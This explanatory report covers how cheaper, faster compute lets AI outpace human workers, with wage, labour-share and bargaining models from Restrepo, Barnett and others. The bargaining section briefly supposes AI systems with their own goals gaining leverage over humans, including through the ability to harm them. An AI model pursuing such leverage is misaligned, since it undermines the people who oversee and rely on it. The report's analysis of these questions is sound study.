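# Economic and military consequences of AI outpacing humans as hardware improves

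## How better hardware widens the gap between AI and people

Computers have become cheaper and more powerful for six decades, while human abilities have changed slowly. Once an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do a person's job, further improvements in computing help the AI far more than the person. Economists, AI researchers and scholars of conflict have asked how this affects wages and incomes, whether a country with more AI could dominate one with less, and what terms people could get from AI systems that no longer depended on them.

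Compute is the amount of calculation that chips can perform or that a task uses. Chip makers raise price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Programmers raise algorithmic efficiency, so that a program needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. Companies also buy more chips. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply these three trends to get a combined growth rate of roughly tenfold a year in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper. In this report, AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do. Genewein and colleagues use a lower threshold for AGI, the median person's level on most cognitive tasks, and use ASI, artificial superintelligence, for systems that outperform large groups of experts.

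*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that software may take a long time to reach human level at a task but then tends to overtake people quickly, because hardware already offers speed, memory and focus that brains cannot match. More computing power then widens the gap. But Dror Poleg, who charts the prices of computing and labor from 2010 in *The Price of Compute Collapsed. The Price of Labor Didn’t*, warns that a unit of calculation and an hour of work are not the same kind of thing. Cheaper calculation does not replace accountants until a program can use it to do accounting.

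### Four ways to pull ahead

AI that matches human accountants today can later become cheaper, faster, more numerous or better at the work than they are. These advantages have different causes and may not arrive together.

The simplest way better hardware widens the gap is by making AI cheaper to run. Running a trained model, called inference, gets cheaper for a fixed task whenever a dollar buys more compute or the task needs less of it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used language-model prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of reaching the same score on the same test. For the most cost-effective models, the price fell five- to tenfold a year. They attribute the largest part, about threefold a year, to algorithmic efficiency, and the rest to better chips and competition among sellers. Building more chips does not directly affect this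 calculation, though a shortage would keep prices up.

Speed is harder to improve because a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chips must read from memory the model's parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives the cost of speed from this constraint. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, reads at most 3.3 terabytes a second. If each token requires a full read, a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters can produce at most about 47 tokens a second on one chip. One read can serve many customers' requests at once, so slow service in large batches is cheap.

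An operator can speed up a model by spreading it over several chips, each of which reads a part. But the chips must then exchange results at every layer of the model, and the delay grows with the number of chips, so adding too many makes the model slower. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil puts the top speed at 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100 chip, 132 on its successor, the A100, and 152 on the H100. Each generation added roughly 25% to speed at a given cost per token, a modest gain compared with the fall in cost. Better algorithms also increase speed. For example, a small model can draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, which Erdil calculates would make Llama 3 70B about two-thirds faster for the same money. Sellers already charge extra for speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual speed for a higher price, and OpenAI sells a similar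 option.

More hardware also lets operators run more copies of an AI. A person takes about two decades to raise and educate, while a trained model can be duplicated by copying a file, and the copy can include everything the original holds in memory. The number of copies that can run at once is the compute available for inference divided by the compute each copy needs, so it rises in proportion to the supply of compute. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* multiplies a tenfold yearly gain in inference efficiency by a 2.5-fold yearly gain in inference compute to get an "AI population" that grows 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort. The tenfold figure rests partly on falling prices, which already reflect cheaper hardware and thinner margins. With the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for algorithms alone, the AI population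 would grow 7.5-fold a year, still far faster than human research effort.

Quality costs the most to obtain. Developers get better work out of AI by training larger models, training them more cleverly, or letting them reason for longer before they answer, and most of this uses more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, while the cost of any fixed level of performance fell sharply over the same period. A firm that always buys the newest model gets better work but may save no money.

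Could an owner make up for poor quality with sheer numbers? Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that this fails in AI research. Standard growth models treat research effort as a single sum, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. The tasks complement one another, so those that only people can do hold back the whole. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited compute can raise research output by at most a factor of

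(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceiling is about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do nine tenths. A billion extra copies do not lift the ceiling; an AI that can do one more kind of task does. The result depends on tasks being hard to substitute for one another, which is easier to believe of research than of, say, answering customers' letters.

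| Advantage | Better chips | Algorithmic efficiency | More chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | More compute per dollar | Less compute per task | Only by easing shortages |
| Higher speed | Modest gains; memory and networks hold it back | Yes, for example by drafting and checking | Up to a point, then delays between chips grow |
| More copies | Yes, for a given budget | Yes | Yes, in proportion |
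| Better quality | Through larger training runs and longer reasoning | Yes, through better training | Through larger training runs and longer reasoning |

Multiplying the rows of this table together would be a mistake, because they draw on the same gains. If programmers cut the compute that a task needs to a tenth, an owner can run ten times as many copies for the same money, or the same number for a tenth of the money, but not both. Forethought notes that owners can also use the gain for longer reasoning or for fewer, more capable models, and expects them to choose whatever is most profitable. If smarter models turn out to be the better purchase, AI research effort will grow at least as fast as Forethought's estimate for population growth. In some fields, exceptional human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues, though their brains are about the same size.

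Genewein and colleagues list properties of digital systems that grow with compute and have no biological counterpart: faster reading and writing, faster thought, larger working memory, the ability to move to a new machine, exact copying, and the direct sharing of what one copy has learned with the others. They note that people also gain from faster computers, but less. AI still faces physical limits. Experiments on crops or patients can't be rushed, and moving matter takes energy no matter how intelligent the system is.

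Comparing AI with people is harder when people use AI as a tool. The highest chess rating any person has reached is 2882, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) suggests it would have been lower without chess programs for top players to learn from. Genewein and colleagues point out that if tools count, people can match any superintelligence by first building one, so they allow the human side of the comparison only the technology of 2010. For wages, it is more useful to ask whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. An accountant who gets through twice as much work with AI has gained from better hardware, but if the AI would have done as well alone, an employer has little reason to pay for both.

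### A falling cost, with assumed rates

Suppose an AI can do a job as well as a person who earns $50 an hour, but needs $500 of compute to do what the person does in an hour. Suppose also that this cost falls fivefold a year, which is at the lower end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

| Years from now | Cost of the AI for an hour's worth of work | Hours of AI work that $50 buys |
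|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | 0.1 |
| 1 | $100 | 0.5 |
| 2 | $20 | 2.5 |
| 3 | $4 | 12.5 |
| 5 | $0.16 | about 310 |

For the first year, the AI costs at least twice as much as the person. The two costs are equal after about 17 months. By the fifth year, the person's hourly wage buys about 310 hours of the same work from the AI, although the AI has not become any better at it.

Most of the rapid fall in the AI's cost comes from software. If only hardware improved, at the 1.5-fold a year that Genewein and colleagues use, the AI would still cost about $66 an hour after five years and would become cheaper than the person only late in the sixth. The example also leaves out all costs that do not fall as compute gets cheaper. If someone paid $50 an hour must spend six minutes checking each hour's worth of AI work, checking adds $5, and the total can never fall below that. In the third year, checking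 the work costs more than running the AI.

The same arithmetic applies to work that is far too expensive today. Genewein and colleagues take a computation that costs $1 billion and assume its cost falls fourfold a year. After six years it costs about a quarter of a million dollars, and after ten just under $1,000. They add that the largest models may use more compute as fast as it gets cheaper, especially where an opponent is also buying it, as in cyber-defence.

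### Horses, chess and sudden changes of place

A steady fall in cost can have no effect on workers for years and then displace them within months. Andy Jones, one of the first researchers hired by the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples in his five-minute talk *Horses* (2025). Steam engines appeared around 1700 and improved by about 20% a decade. For 120 years this made no difference to horses. Then, according to Jones, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000, but to lose 90% ten years later.

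The chess and horse stories are both broadly right but a little too neat. On the usual Elo formula, going from a 90% score to a 10% score takes a swing of about 760 points, which at 50 points a year is 15 years, not ten. Progress in chess has been steady, though. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best programs' ratings rose fairly regularly from 1984 to 2018, with one jump in 2008 worth about four years of the trend. For horses, Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) gives a slower decline, from more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 to three million in 1960.

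Being overtaken by AI would look more sudden for an individual than for a whole profession, because a profession's members range widely in skill, from beginners to masters. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to above that of the world's best player. Any one player's skill falls in a narrow band of that range, and the programs passed through each band in a few years.

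Jones adds a third case from his own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. That December, Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions had stopped reaching him, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at, by his estimate, a thousandth of his cost. This is one person's account of part of his job, and his employer makes Claude, but it does show people asking far more questions once answers were nearly free.

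The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1983, before Jones did, to argue that human labour would lose its central role in production. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote their essay in reply. They accept that demand for work can collapse while demand for what it produces keeps growing, as happened with horses and transport. But people, unlike horses, own all the private wealth in capitalist economies, so those who own some of the machines that replace them can draw an income from them, though most people own little. People can also vote. Alaskans voted two to one for the amendment that set up a fund from the state's oil revenue, and in 2014 the fund paid each eligible resident $1,884. People can revolt, too, and they want some services, such as coaching or counselling, from another person.

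The number of horses fell because their owners stopped breeding and keeping unprofitable animals. Employers do not breed workers, so the comparable measures for people are wages and employment. How much a fall in these would hurt people depends on what other means of support they have.

### Bargaining position

A party's outside option is what it gets if no agreement is reached. Its bargaining position is the share of a joint gain it can expect, given both sides' outside options and how much each needs the other. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties will settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options. If they are dividing money and are otherwise evenly matched, they would split the gain equally.

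If the $50-an-hour worker in the earlier example does work worth $80 an hour to a firm and could earn $20 elsewhere, a deal makes the two of them $60 an hour better off in total, and an equal split gives a wage of $50. While the AI costs more than $80 an hour, the firm's only alternative is to leave the work undone, so the wage stays at $50. Below $80, the firm could run the AI at a profit, and each further dollar off the AI's cost lowers the wage by 50 cents. When the AI's cost reaches $20, at the end of the second year, the firm gains nothing by paying the worker more than the $20 available elsewhere. The wage therefore holds for nearly 14 months and then falls from $50 to $20 in about ten, although the worker's skill hasn't changed.

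The worker may still sign at $20, since the job is no worse than the alternative. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a theory on this distinction. Bargaining guarantees each side only its outside option, so even a peaceful, voluntary agreement can leave one party worse off than if the two had never met. Mohseni finds that the weaker side can have leverage in two ways, by supplying something the stronger side needs or by being able to harm it if talks fail, as strikers do.

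If a buyer can get the same input from several identical suppliers, the suppliers will undercut each other until each receives only what it could get without the sale, however badly the buyer needs the input. In Mohseni's terms, leverage belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint. Unions, cartels and ownership of scarce chips can all create one.

These ideas apply to three relations, and an answer for one of them does not carry over to the others.

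Workers and owners of AI bargain over income. If they don't reach a deal, the worker can turn to another job, savings or public support, and the owner can run the machines without the worker. Both normally live under the same government, which can redistribute income between them.

No government has authority over both the states with more AI and the states with less. If two states can't agree, each gets what it could keep through a stand-off or a war, so the ability to harm the other matters more than it does in a wage negotiation. A country's position abroad can improve while most of its citizens' position at home worsens, for instance if its firms own the best AI and employ few people.

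The third relation would be between humans and AI systems that pursue their own aims. Mohseni assumes only that these systems act as if they had goals, which can differ from what their developers intended, and not that they have feelings or an inner life. The AI's outside option would be what it could produce without labour, chips or electricity supplied by humans, and it improves as machines take over the supply of each. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the people who control it do the bargaining, and the relation is again between owners and workers, or between states.

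## The view that human work becomes a vanishing part of the economy

In the bargaining example, a worker's pay fell from $50 an hour to $20 as an AI that could do the same job got cheaper. The worker could still earn $20 in other jobs. The economic argument that human work will dwindle to almost nothing starts from the premise that AI can do those jobs too.

Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale University and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models this view formally in *We Won't be Missed*. He concludes that people would still work and that their total wages could be higher than they are now. But wages would no longer keep pace with the economy, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to wages, would tend towards zero.

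### Work by people and work by compute

Restrepo treats the economy as a very long list of kinds of work. For each kind, written ω, the amount that gets done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω),

where L(ω) is the number of people doing it, Q(ω) is the compute that goes into it, and α(ω) is the compute it takes to do what one person does. If α for bookkeeping is 10 units, then 30 units of compute do the work of three bookkeepers. An infinite α means that no program can do the work, however many chips it runs on.

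The model assumes that every α eventually becomes finite and settles at some level, which is Restrepo's definition of AGI, and that total compute grows without limit. AGI in this sense is a way to turn compute into work. It is not necessarily worth using for every task, because compute used for one task is not available for another.

For physical jobs, Restrepo uses Q for a bundle of compute and energy that AI systems use to run machines. He also assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. His example is an AI therapist that never tires, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. It might cost too much to be practical, but its α would be finite. The model does not cover customers who would accept only a person, whatever the price.

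### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Bottleneck work must expand or become ever more valuable for the economy to keep growing. Restrepo suggests it might include producing energy, feeding and housing people, logistics, science and national defence. Other work is supplementary, which means the economy can grow indefinitely while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. His examples are crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics. These are only illustrations, and the boundary between the two kinds of work depends on what people in the future want.

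Restrepo proves that compute is eventually used in every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose only people maintained power lines. As compute expanded in all other work while the number of line workers stayed about the same, maintenance would become scarce, and its price would rise until it was profitable to use some compute for it. People may go on doing the job alongside the AI, but their numbers would no longer limit growth. This removes the ceiling that Tadepalli calculated for AI research, which comes from the tasks only people can do.

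David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage seems to contradict this view. It holds that two trading partners both gain if each concentrates on what it does relatively best, so people and AI should divide the work between them. Restrepo replies that the principle requires only one of the partners to specialise. If one is far larger, it produces some of everything, and its costs set the prices at which the smaller one sells.

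### Output as a sum

Before AGI, people and computers need each other. In a simple economy where output is the square root of human work times computer work, four times as many computers only double output, and without people there is no output at all. Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, a person who does some of it merely frees the compute that would have done it instead. Total output then approaches a sum:

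Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s)).

Here A is the output that one unit of compute produces, Q is all the compute in the economy, and H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), the compute-equivalent of that skill, is the compute needed to replace one worker who has it. A skill may cover several tasks, and Restrepo uses the one that needs the most compute, because a worker saves the most compute by doing that task. Supplementary work reserved for people adds a bounded amount.

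In a competitive market, workers earn what their work adds to output, so

wage = A × CEU(s).

The wage does not drop to zero when AI can do a job, because the compute needed to do it has other uses. In supplementary work that is not automated, people earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, since employers would otherwise switch to compute. Employers don't use AI for this work because plenty of people already do it cheaply, so the work cannot be a source of steadily rising pay.

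For example, suppose an economy has 100 equally skilled workers. Ten units of compute can replace one worker, and each unit produces $5 an hour, so a worker earns $50 an hour.

| | Units of compute | Units that replace one worker | Output per unit, per hour | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 10 | $5 | $50 | 50% |
| Ten times the compute | 10,000 | 10 | $5 | $50 | 9% |
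| Every program ten times as efficient | 1,000 | 1 | $50 | $50 | 9% |
| Both | 10,000 | 1 | $50 | $50 | 1% |

If half the workers in the bottom row stayed home, output would fall by half a percent. Restrepo writes that if half of today's workers did so, the economy would collapse. The paper's title refers to this difference.

### How low the labour share could go

Because no skill earns more than its compute-equivalent, the labour share has an upper bound:

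labour share ≤ Σ CEU(s)H(s) / (Q + Σ CEU(s)H(s)).

The bound is the human share of the economy's total computing capacity, with people counted in units of compute. For a sense of scale, Restrepo uses estimates that the human brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, and puts the world's present computing capacity at 10^21.

That last figure is already far too low. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts an H100 as 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so this site has about 2.9 × 10^21. Epoch AI estimated the world total at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s at the end of March 2026, or about 4 × 10^22 operations a second.

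Eight billion people at 10^16 operations a second each come to 8 × 10^25. The bound is therefore

8 × 10^25 / (4 × 10^22 + 8 × 10^25) ≈ 99.95%.

The bound currently rules out almost nothing, because all the AI chips in the world could replace only about four million people, even with programs that could do every job at the speed of a brain. The labour share could collapse only after compute had grown several thousandfold.

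| World compute, compared with March 2026 | Bound at 10^15 per person | Bound at 10^16 per person | Bound at 10^18 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 99.5% | 99.95% | over 99.99% |
| 2,000 times | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 20,000 times | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 200,000 times | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 2 million times | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would be 2,000 times as large after about seven years and 200,000 times as large after about eleven. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second. The bound would then be less than one part in 10^28.

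The brain's speed is only a stand-in for the compute a program would need to do a person's work. A pocket calculator does arithmetic with far less computation than a brain uses, while a robot plumber might need more. Every gain in software shrinks the human side of the ratio, and new chips enlarge the AI side. The calculation also overstates the human side by counting children, pensioners and hours of sleep. The bound applies only once AI can do all the bottleneck work. Until then, people can earn more than their compute-equivalent because AI can't do some of their work, however much compute it has.

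### What an upgrade does to pay

Adding chips doesn't change A or the compute-equivalent of any skill, so wages stay the same while output grows. All of the extra income goes to the owners of the chips.

Better software has the same effect if it improves every task equally. Suppose every program becomes k times as efficient. Each skill's compute-equivalent falls to CEU/k, but a unit of compute now does k times as much, so its output rises from A to kA. The wage is kA × CEU/k = A × CEU, the same as before.

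This is consistent with the falling-cost example, in which the AI's price for an hour's worth of work dropped from $500 to 16 cents, because only one job got cheaper there. If AI gets better at everything at once, the things workers buy get cheaper at the same rate as the work they sell.

Real software improves less evenly. Suppose an economy has 100 skills, each used for one task, buyers always spend 1% of their money on each task, and all workers start on the same wage. AI then becomes four times as efficient, but only at bookkeeping. The compute needed to match a bookkeeper falls to a quarter of what it was. Since bookkeeping is only 1% of the economy, output per unit of compute rises by a factor of only 4^0.01, or 1.4%. Bookkeepers lose about 75% of their pay, everyone else gains 1.4%, and total wages rise slightly.

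Each later improvement at another task raises bookkeepers' pay by 1.4%. When AI has become four times as efficient at all 100 tasks, their pay is back where it started. People therefore lose most when AI improves first at the work they do, and their pay does not fully recover until AI has improved as much at the other tasks. A worker whose skill covers several tasks is safer, because their pay falls only to the level set by the next most demanding of those tasks.

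New technology can raise wages permanently. Restrepo extends the model by letting compute do scientific research, which multiplies all output by a technology level Z. Ideas get harder to find as Z rises, and β measures how quickly. If compute grows at rate g, technology eventually grows at g/β and output at g + g/β. A production worker's wage is then Z × A × CEU, so it grows as fast as technology. With compute growing 20% a year and β equal to 2, wages would rise 10% a year and output 30%, so workers' share of income would keep shrinking.

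### Why total wages might not fall

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't be lower with AGI than they were before it. If a small group with a typical mix of skills moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, it would earn as much as it did before AGI. If that were more than the group earned in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive market already gets the most output it can from its workers and chips, so the group must earn at least as much in the AGI economy as it did before.

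The proof applies only to total wages, so an individual's wage could still fall. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would need fields, water and energy, and they would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if such inputs are scarce. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

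How suddenly the change affects workers depends on whether chips or programs are in short supply. If programs exist for most work but chips are scarce, owners use the chips first on the tasks that need the least compute. Workers gradually move to harder tasks, and total wages rise throughout, despite temporary falls in pay. If chips are plentiful and programs lag, AI takes over a task as soon as a program can do it. The wage for a skill then drops abruptly when AI can do the last task that skill covers, because the old wage included a premium for work that nothing else could do. Given the figures for today's compute, chips would be scarce if programs needed as much computation as a brain, so the change would be gradual. There would be no chip shortage if programs needed a thousandth as much.

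### Wages with a fixed supply of land

Scarce land is central to a darker forecast by Matthew Barnett in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Barnett uses a standard production function:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1.

In this formula A stands for the level of technology, L for labour, K for capital such as factories and roads, and W for land or any other essential input that investment can't increase. AI systems that can replace people in every job count as labour. The wage is the output that one more worker adds, a A L^(a−1) K^b W^c, and it falls as L grows unless the other variables rise enough to offset this.

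Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and that technology doesn't change. If AI and investment multiply both labour and capital by a thousand, the wage is multiplied by 1000^(0.6 − 1 + 0.3), or 1000^(−0.1), so it falls to about half of what it was. If labour grows a thousandfold and capital doesn't grow, the wage is multiplied by 1000^(−0.4) and falls to about 6% of what it was.

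| | Labour and capital both × 1,000 | Labour alone × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 50% of before | 6% of before |
| Total output | 500 times | 63 times |
| Rent on a piece of land | 500 times | 63 times |
| Gain in technology that would keep the wage level | 2 times | 16 times |

Land rents rise with output, so workers lose more than a halved wage suggests. When labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, an hour's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Growing food requires land, and Barnett imagines AI's owners bidding for land to run more hardware on, until some people can no longer afford food on their wages.

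Barnett separates his long-run forecast from the near term, when ordinary physical capital may be the scarce input. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the length of the American railway network would take enormous planning and many permits. The number of AI workers could therefore grow faster than the physical capital they need, as in the right-hand column of the table. But AI would also help to build infrastructure and do research, and Barnett thinks new technology may well keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives.

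In the long run he expects invention to run out. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, growing amounts of AI and capital must share a fixed amount of land, as growing populations did before the Industrial Revolution. Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* also treats AGI as extra labour in a standard model. In his model, output soon doubles roughly every year, though he too expects limits on land, energy and minerals to end this growth eventually.

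In farming societies, when wages fell below what people needed to live, some starved, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Barnett points out that AI removes this lower limit on wages. The lowest sustainable price of work becomes the cost of running an AI, and if that is less than the cost of keeping a person alive, wages can settle below what anyone can live on.

He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. He guessed these odds rather than calculating them, and he took into account laws that protect human workers and customers who prefer to hire people.

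### Comparative advantage and a living wage

People will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if AI is better at everything. This is a common reply to forecasts like Barnett's. It implies that there will be work for people to do, but it doesn't determine how much that work will pay.

Suppose that a machine rents for $1 an hour and can either write ten reports or check four contracts in that time, while a person can write one report or check one contract in an hour. Each contract checked means 2.5 fewer reports from the machine but only one fewer from the person. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in checking contracts, and both sides gain if the person specialises in it. But the machine checks a contract for 25 cents, so nobody will pay the person more than 25 cents an hour. If the machine's rent falls to 10 cents an hour, the person's comparative advantage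 doesn't change, but the most they can earn falls to 2.5 cents an hour.

Whether anyone could live on 25 cents depends on the price of food and shelter. In Restrepo's economy, AI makes these cheaper along with everything else, but in Barnett's they require land that AI's owners also want.

### Where the two models part

Restrepo and Barnett reach different results because they make different assumptions about what can grow. Restrepo assumes that compute and the energy bundled with it can expand without limit, and that doubling all inputs doubles output. An extra unit of compute stays just as useful however much there already is, so the worker it could replace keeps the same wage. Barnett assumes that one essential input is fixed, so each additional AI adds less than the last, and the person competing with it earns less too.

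The models agree more than they seem to once income other than wages is counted. Restrepo notes that the sum of wages and land rents would rise even with scarce land, and Barnett's formula gives the same result. In an example where output starts at 100, workers get 60, owners of capital 30 and landowners 10. After labour and capital grow a thousandfold, human workers together earn about 30 and landowners about 5,000. People who live on wages alone are worse off, even though the economy is 500 times as large. How bad the outcome is depends largely on who owns the land and the machines.

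If land earns a tenth of national income, its scarcity lowers wages slowly. Labour and capital would have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut wages to a tenth of their current level, and a tenfold improvement in technology would offset that fall. Land scarcity alone is therefore a weak reason to expect starvation wages by 2045. The near-term danger in Barnett's argument is that AI workers could multiply much faster than factories, power lines and machines. Restrepo's model can't show this danger because it has no separate stock of physical capital that could fall behind.

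### Who would pay for the machines

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues conclude in *Robots Are Us* that automation can leave everyone worse off in the long run if the people who lose wages are also the people whose savings pay for new machines.

The result depends on following people through their lives. Young people work and save part of their wages, and old people live on the machines and software that their savings bought. Suppose the young earn 60 and save a quarter, so 15 goes into new capital. Automation then raises total output but cuts wages to 50. Today's old people, who own the machines, earn more and spend the gains. The young now save only 12.5, so the next generation starts with a sixth less capital. With less capital to work with, its members also earn and save less.

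Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, contrasts this approach with an earlier model by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which has a single agent instead of successive generations and so can't show the old gaining at the expense of the young. Kotlikoff also thinks poorer generations demand less of what the software could supply.

Such a decline can happen without fixed land or AI that can do every job, but only if the owners of machines spend most of what they earn. If they reinvested their profits, or left them to their children, investment could keep growing while wages fell. Benzell and colleagues conclude that carefully designed redistribution can prevent the decline. Cruder measures, such as weakening intellectual property rights or restricting the supply of labour, can make it worse.

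### How much work the sun could power

None of these models determines how many AI workers there could be. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has greatly influenced how AI developers think about AGI, estimates a physical limit on that number in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*.

About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the Earth's atmosphere. Capturing 5% of that would give 10^16 watts, or a little over a million watts for each person alive. A human brain runs on 20 watts. If computers were as energy-efficient as brains, a million watts could run 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI for every person. The same power could instead run 10,000 robots per person, if each robot used the 100 watts that a human body needs.

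Shulman then estimates the value of the AIs' work. Each would work all 8,760 hours of the year. At $100 an hour, which millions of Americans already earn, each would do about $880,000 worth of work a year, which he rounds to a million. With 50,000 AIs per person, that comes to roughly $50 billion a year per person. If AIs and people earned the same for the same work, people would receive about 0.002% of all pay.

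Computers are still much less energy-efficient than brains. The Colossus 2 data centre draws 1,246 megawatts for its 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 845 watts each. Shulman suggests that one H100 may do about as much computation as a brain, in which case today's hardware uses some 40 times as much power as a brain. A million watts per person would then support about 1,200 brain-equivalents for each person, or about 230 if matching a brain takes 10^16 operations a second. Even 230 per person would far outnumber the human workforce, but supplying a million watts per person would take roughly a thousand times the energy that people use now, and today there is only one H100-equivalent for every 400 people.

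The $50 billion figure measures quantity at today's prices, and those prices would change. Shulman gives the example of the clerks who once worked as "computers". Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic as those clerks did, but the arithmetic is not worth billions of times their wages, because the other kinds of work it had to be combined with did not grow to match. He estimates that in the past, doubling the world's compute raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. He expects this to rise to a full doubling or more as AI takes on the rest of the work. In Restrepo's model economy, output eventually doubles whenever compute does.

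If land is fixed, the extra workers would be worth less. With the same illustrative exponents and no new technology, multiplying labour and capital by 50,000 would cut the value of an hour's work to about a third, which would reduce Shulman's $50 billion to about $17 billion. If capital did not grow, Shulman's figure would fall to about $660 million.

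## The view that people stay economically important

In Restrepo's model, the labour share falls towards zero because enough compute can eventually do any work that growth depends on. Economists who expect people to stay important mostly dispute that assumption or think it will take a long time to come true. If AI can never do some of this work, the economy will always need people for it, however cheap and capable AI becomes. Otherwise, the decline is only delayed, although a delay of decades would matter a great deal to anyone living through it.

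As in Restrepo's model, pay can hold up even if the labour share does not.

### Scarce work in a rich economy

When productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others, the products of the fast industries get cheap, and the slow industries take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. In 1800 most spending went on food. Farming has since become so productive that people in rich countries spend little of their income on food, while education and health care have become relatively expensive. *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong 2026) cites estimates that since 1950 the prices of health care, education and personal services have risen 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than those of consumer goods. Over 75 years, that makes these services 1.6 to 2.6 times as expensive, relative to goods, as they were in 1950.

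Suppose an hour's work produces either one shirt or one music lesson, and people always want equal numbers of the two. In 20 hours they get ten of each, and half their spending goes on lessons. Then machinery makes shirt-making ten times as productive. Twenty hours now yield about 18 of each, and 91% of spending goes on lessons. Teachers work as before, but a lesson now buys ten shirts instead of one. However good the machinery gets, 20 hours can never yield more than 20 of each, because every lesson still takes an hour. The need for teachers' time makes them valuable, but it also keeps the economy from growing much.

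In practice, buyers change the mix when prices change. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily they switch to whatever has become cheaper. As a good gets cheaper, its share of their spending falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The table shows a case where AI makes all the shirts, only people can teach, and spending starts out evenly divided between shirts and lessons. Teaching is then the only human work, so the share of total spending that goes to lessons is also the labour share.

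| Fall in the price of shirts relative to lessons | Labour share, elasticity 0.5 | Labour share, elasticity 1 | Labour share, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10-fold | 76% | 50% | 24% |
| 1,000-fold | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |

Even in the right-hand column, the price of a lesson buys a thousand or a million times as many shirts as before, so teachers grow rich even as their share of income shrinks towards zero. Their pay stays high because only people can teach. If AI could teach as well as people do, the price of a lesson would fall towards the cost of running the AI, whatever the elasticity.

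Carl Shulman, who discussed the Baumol effect in the 80,000 Hours interview, thinks most of the work that economists name as a lasting bottleneck would not remain one. They mention management, marketing and entrepreneurship, but people learn to do these jobs, and AI that can learn any human occupation could learn them too. Without dexterous robots, people would end up doing manual work under the direction of AI systems, which Shulman expects to last only until manufacturers build enough good robots. Some things, such as the original Mona Lisa, would always be scarce, but owning them would make someone rich without creating many jobs.

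Wong argues that human work will always keep some economic value. AI learns from records such as text and images, but some skills come only from living through situations that no record fully captures. For example, a teacher senses that a pupil has shut down, or a doctor draws on years of giving patients bad news. In Wong's model, many tasks need both this first-hand skill and book knowledge, and no amount of one makes up for having none of the other. AI has no first-hand skill in the model, so it can't do these tasks at all, however cheap compute becomes.

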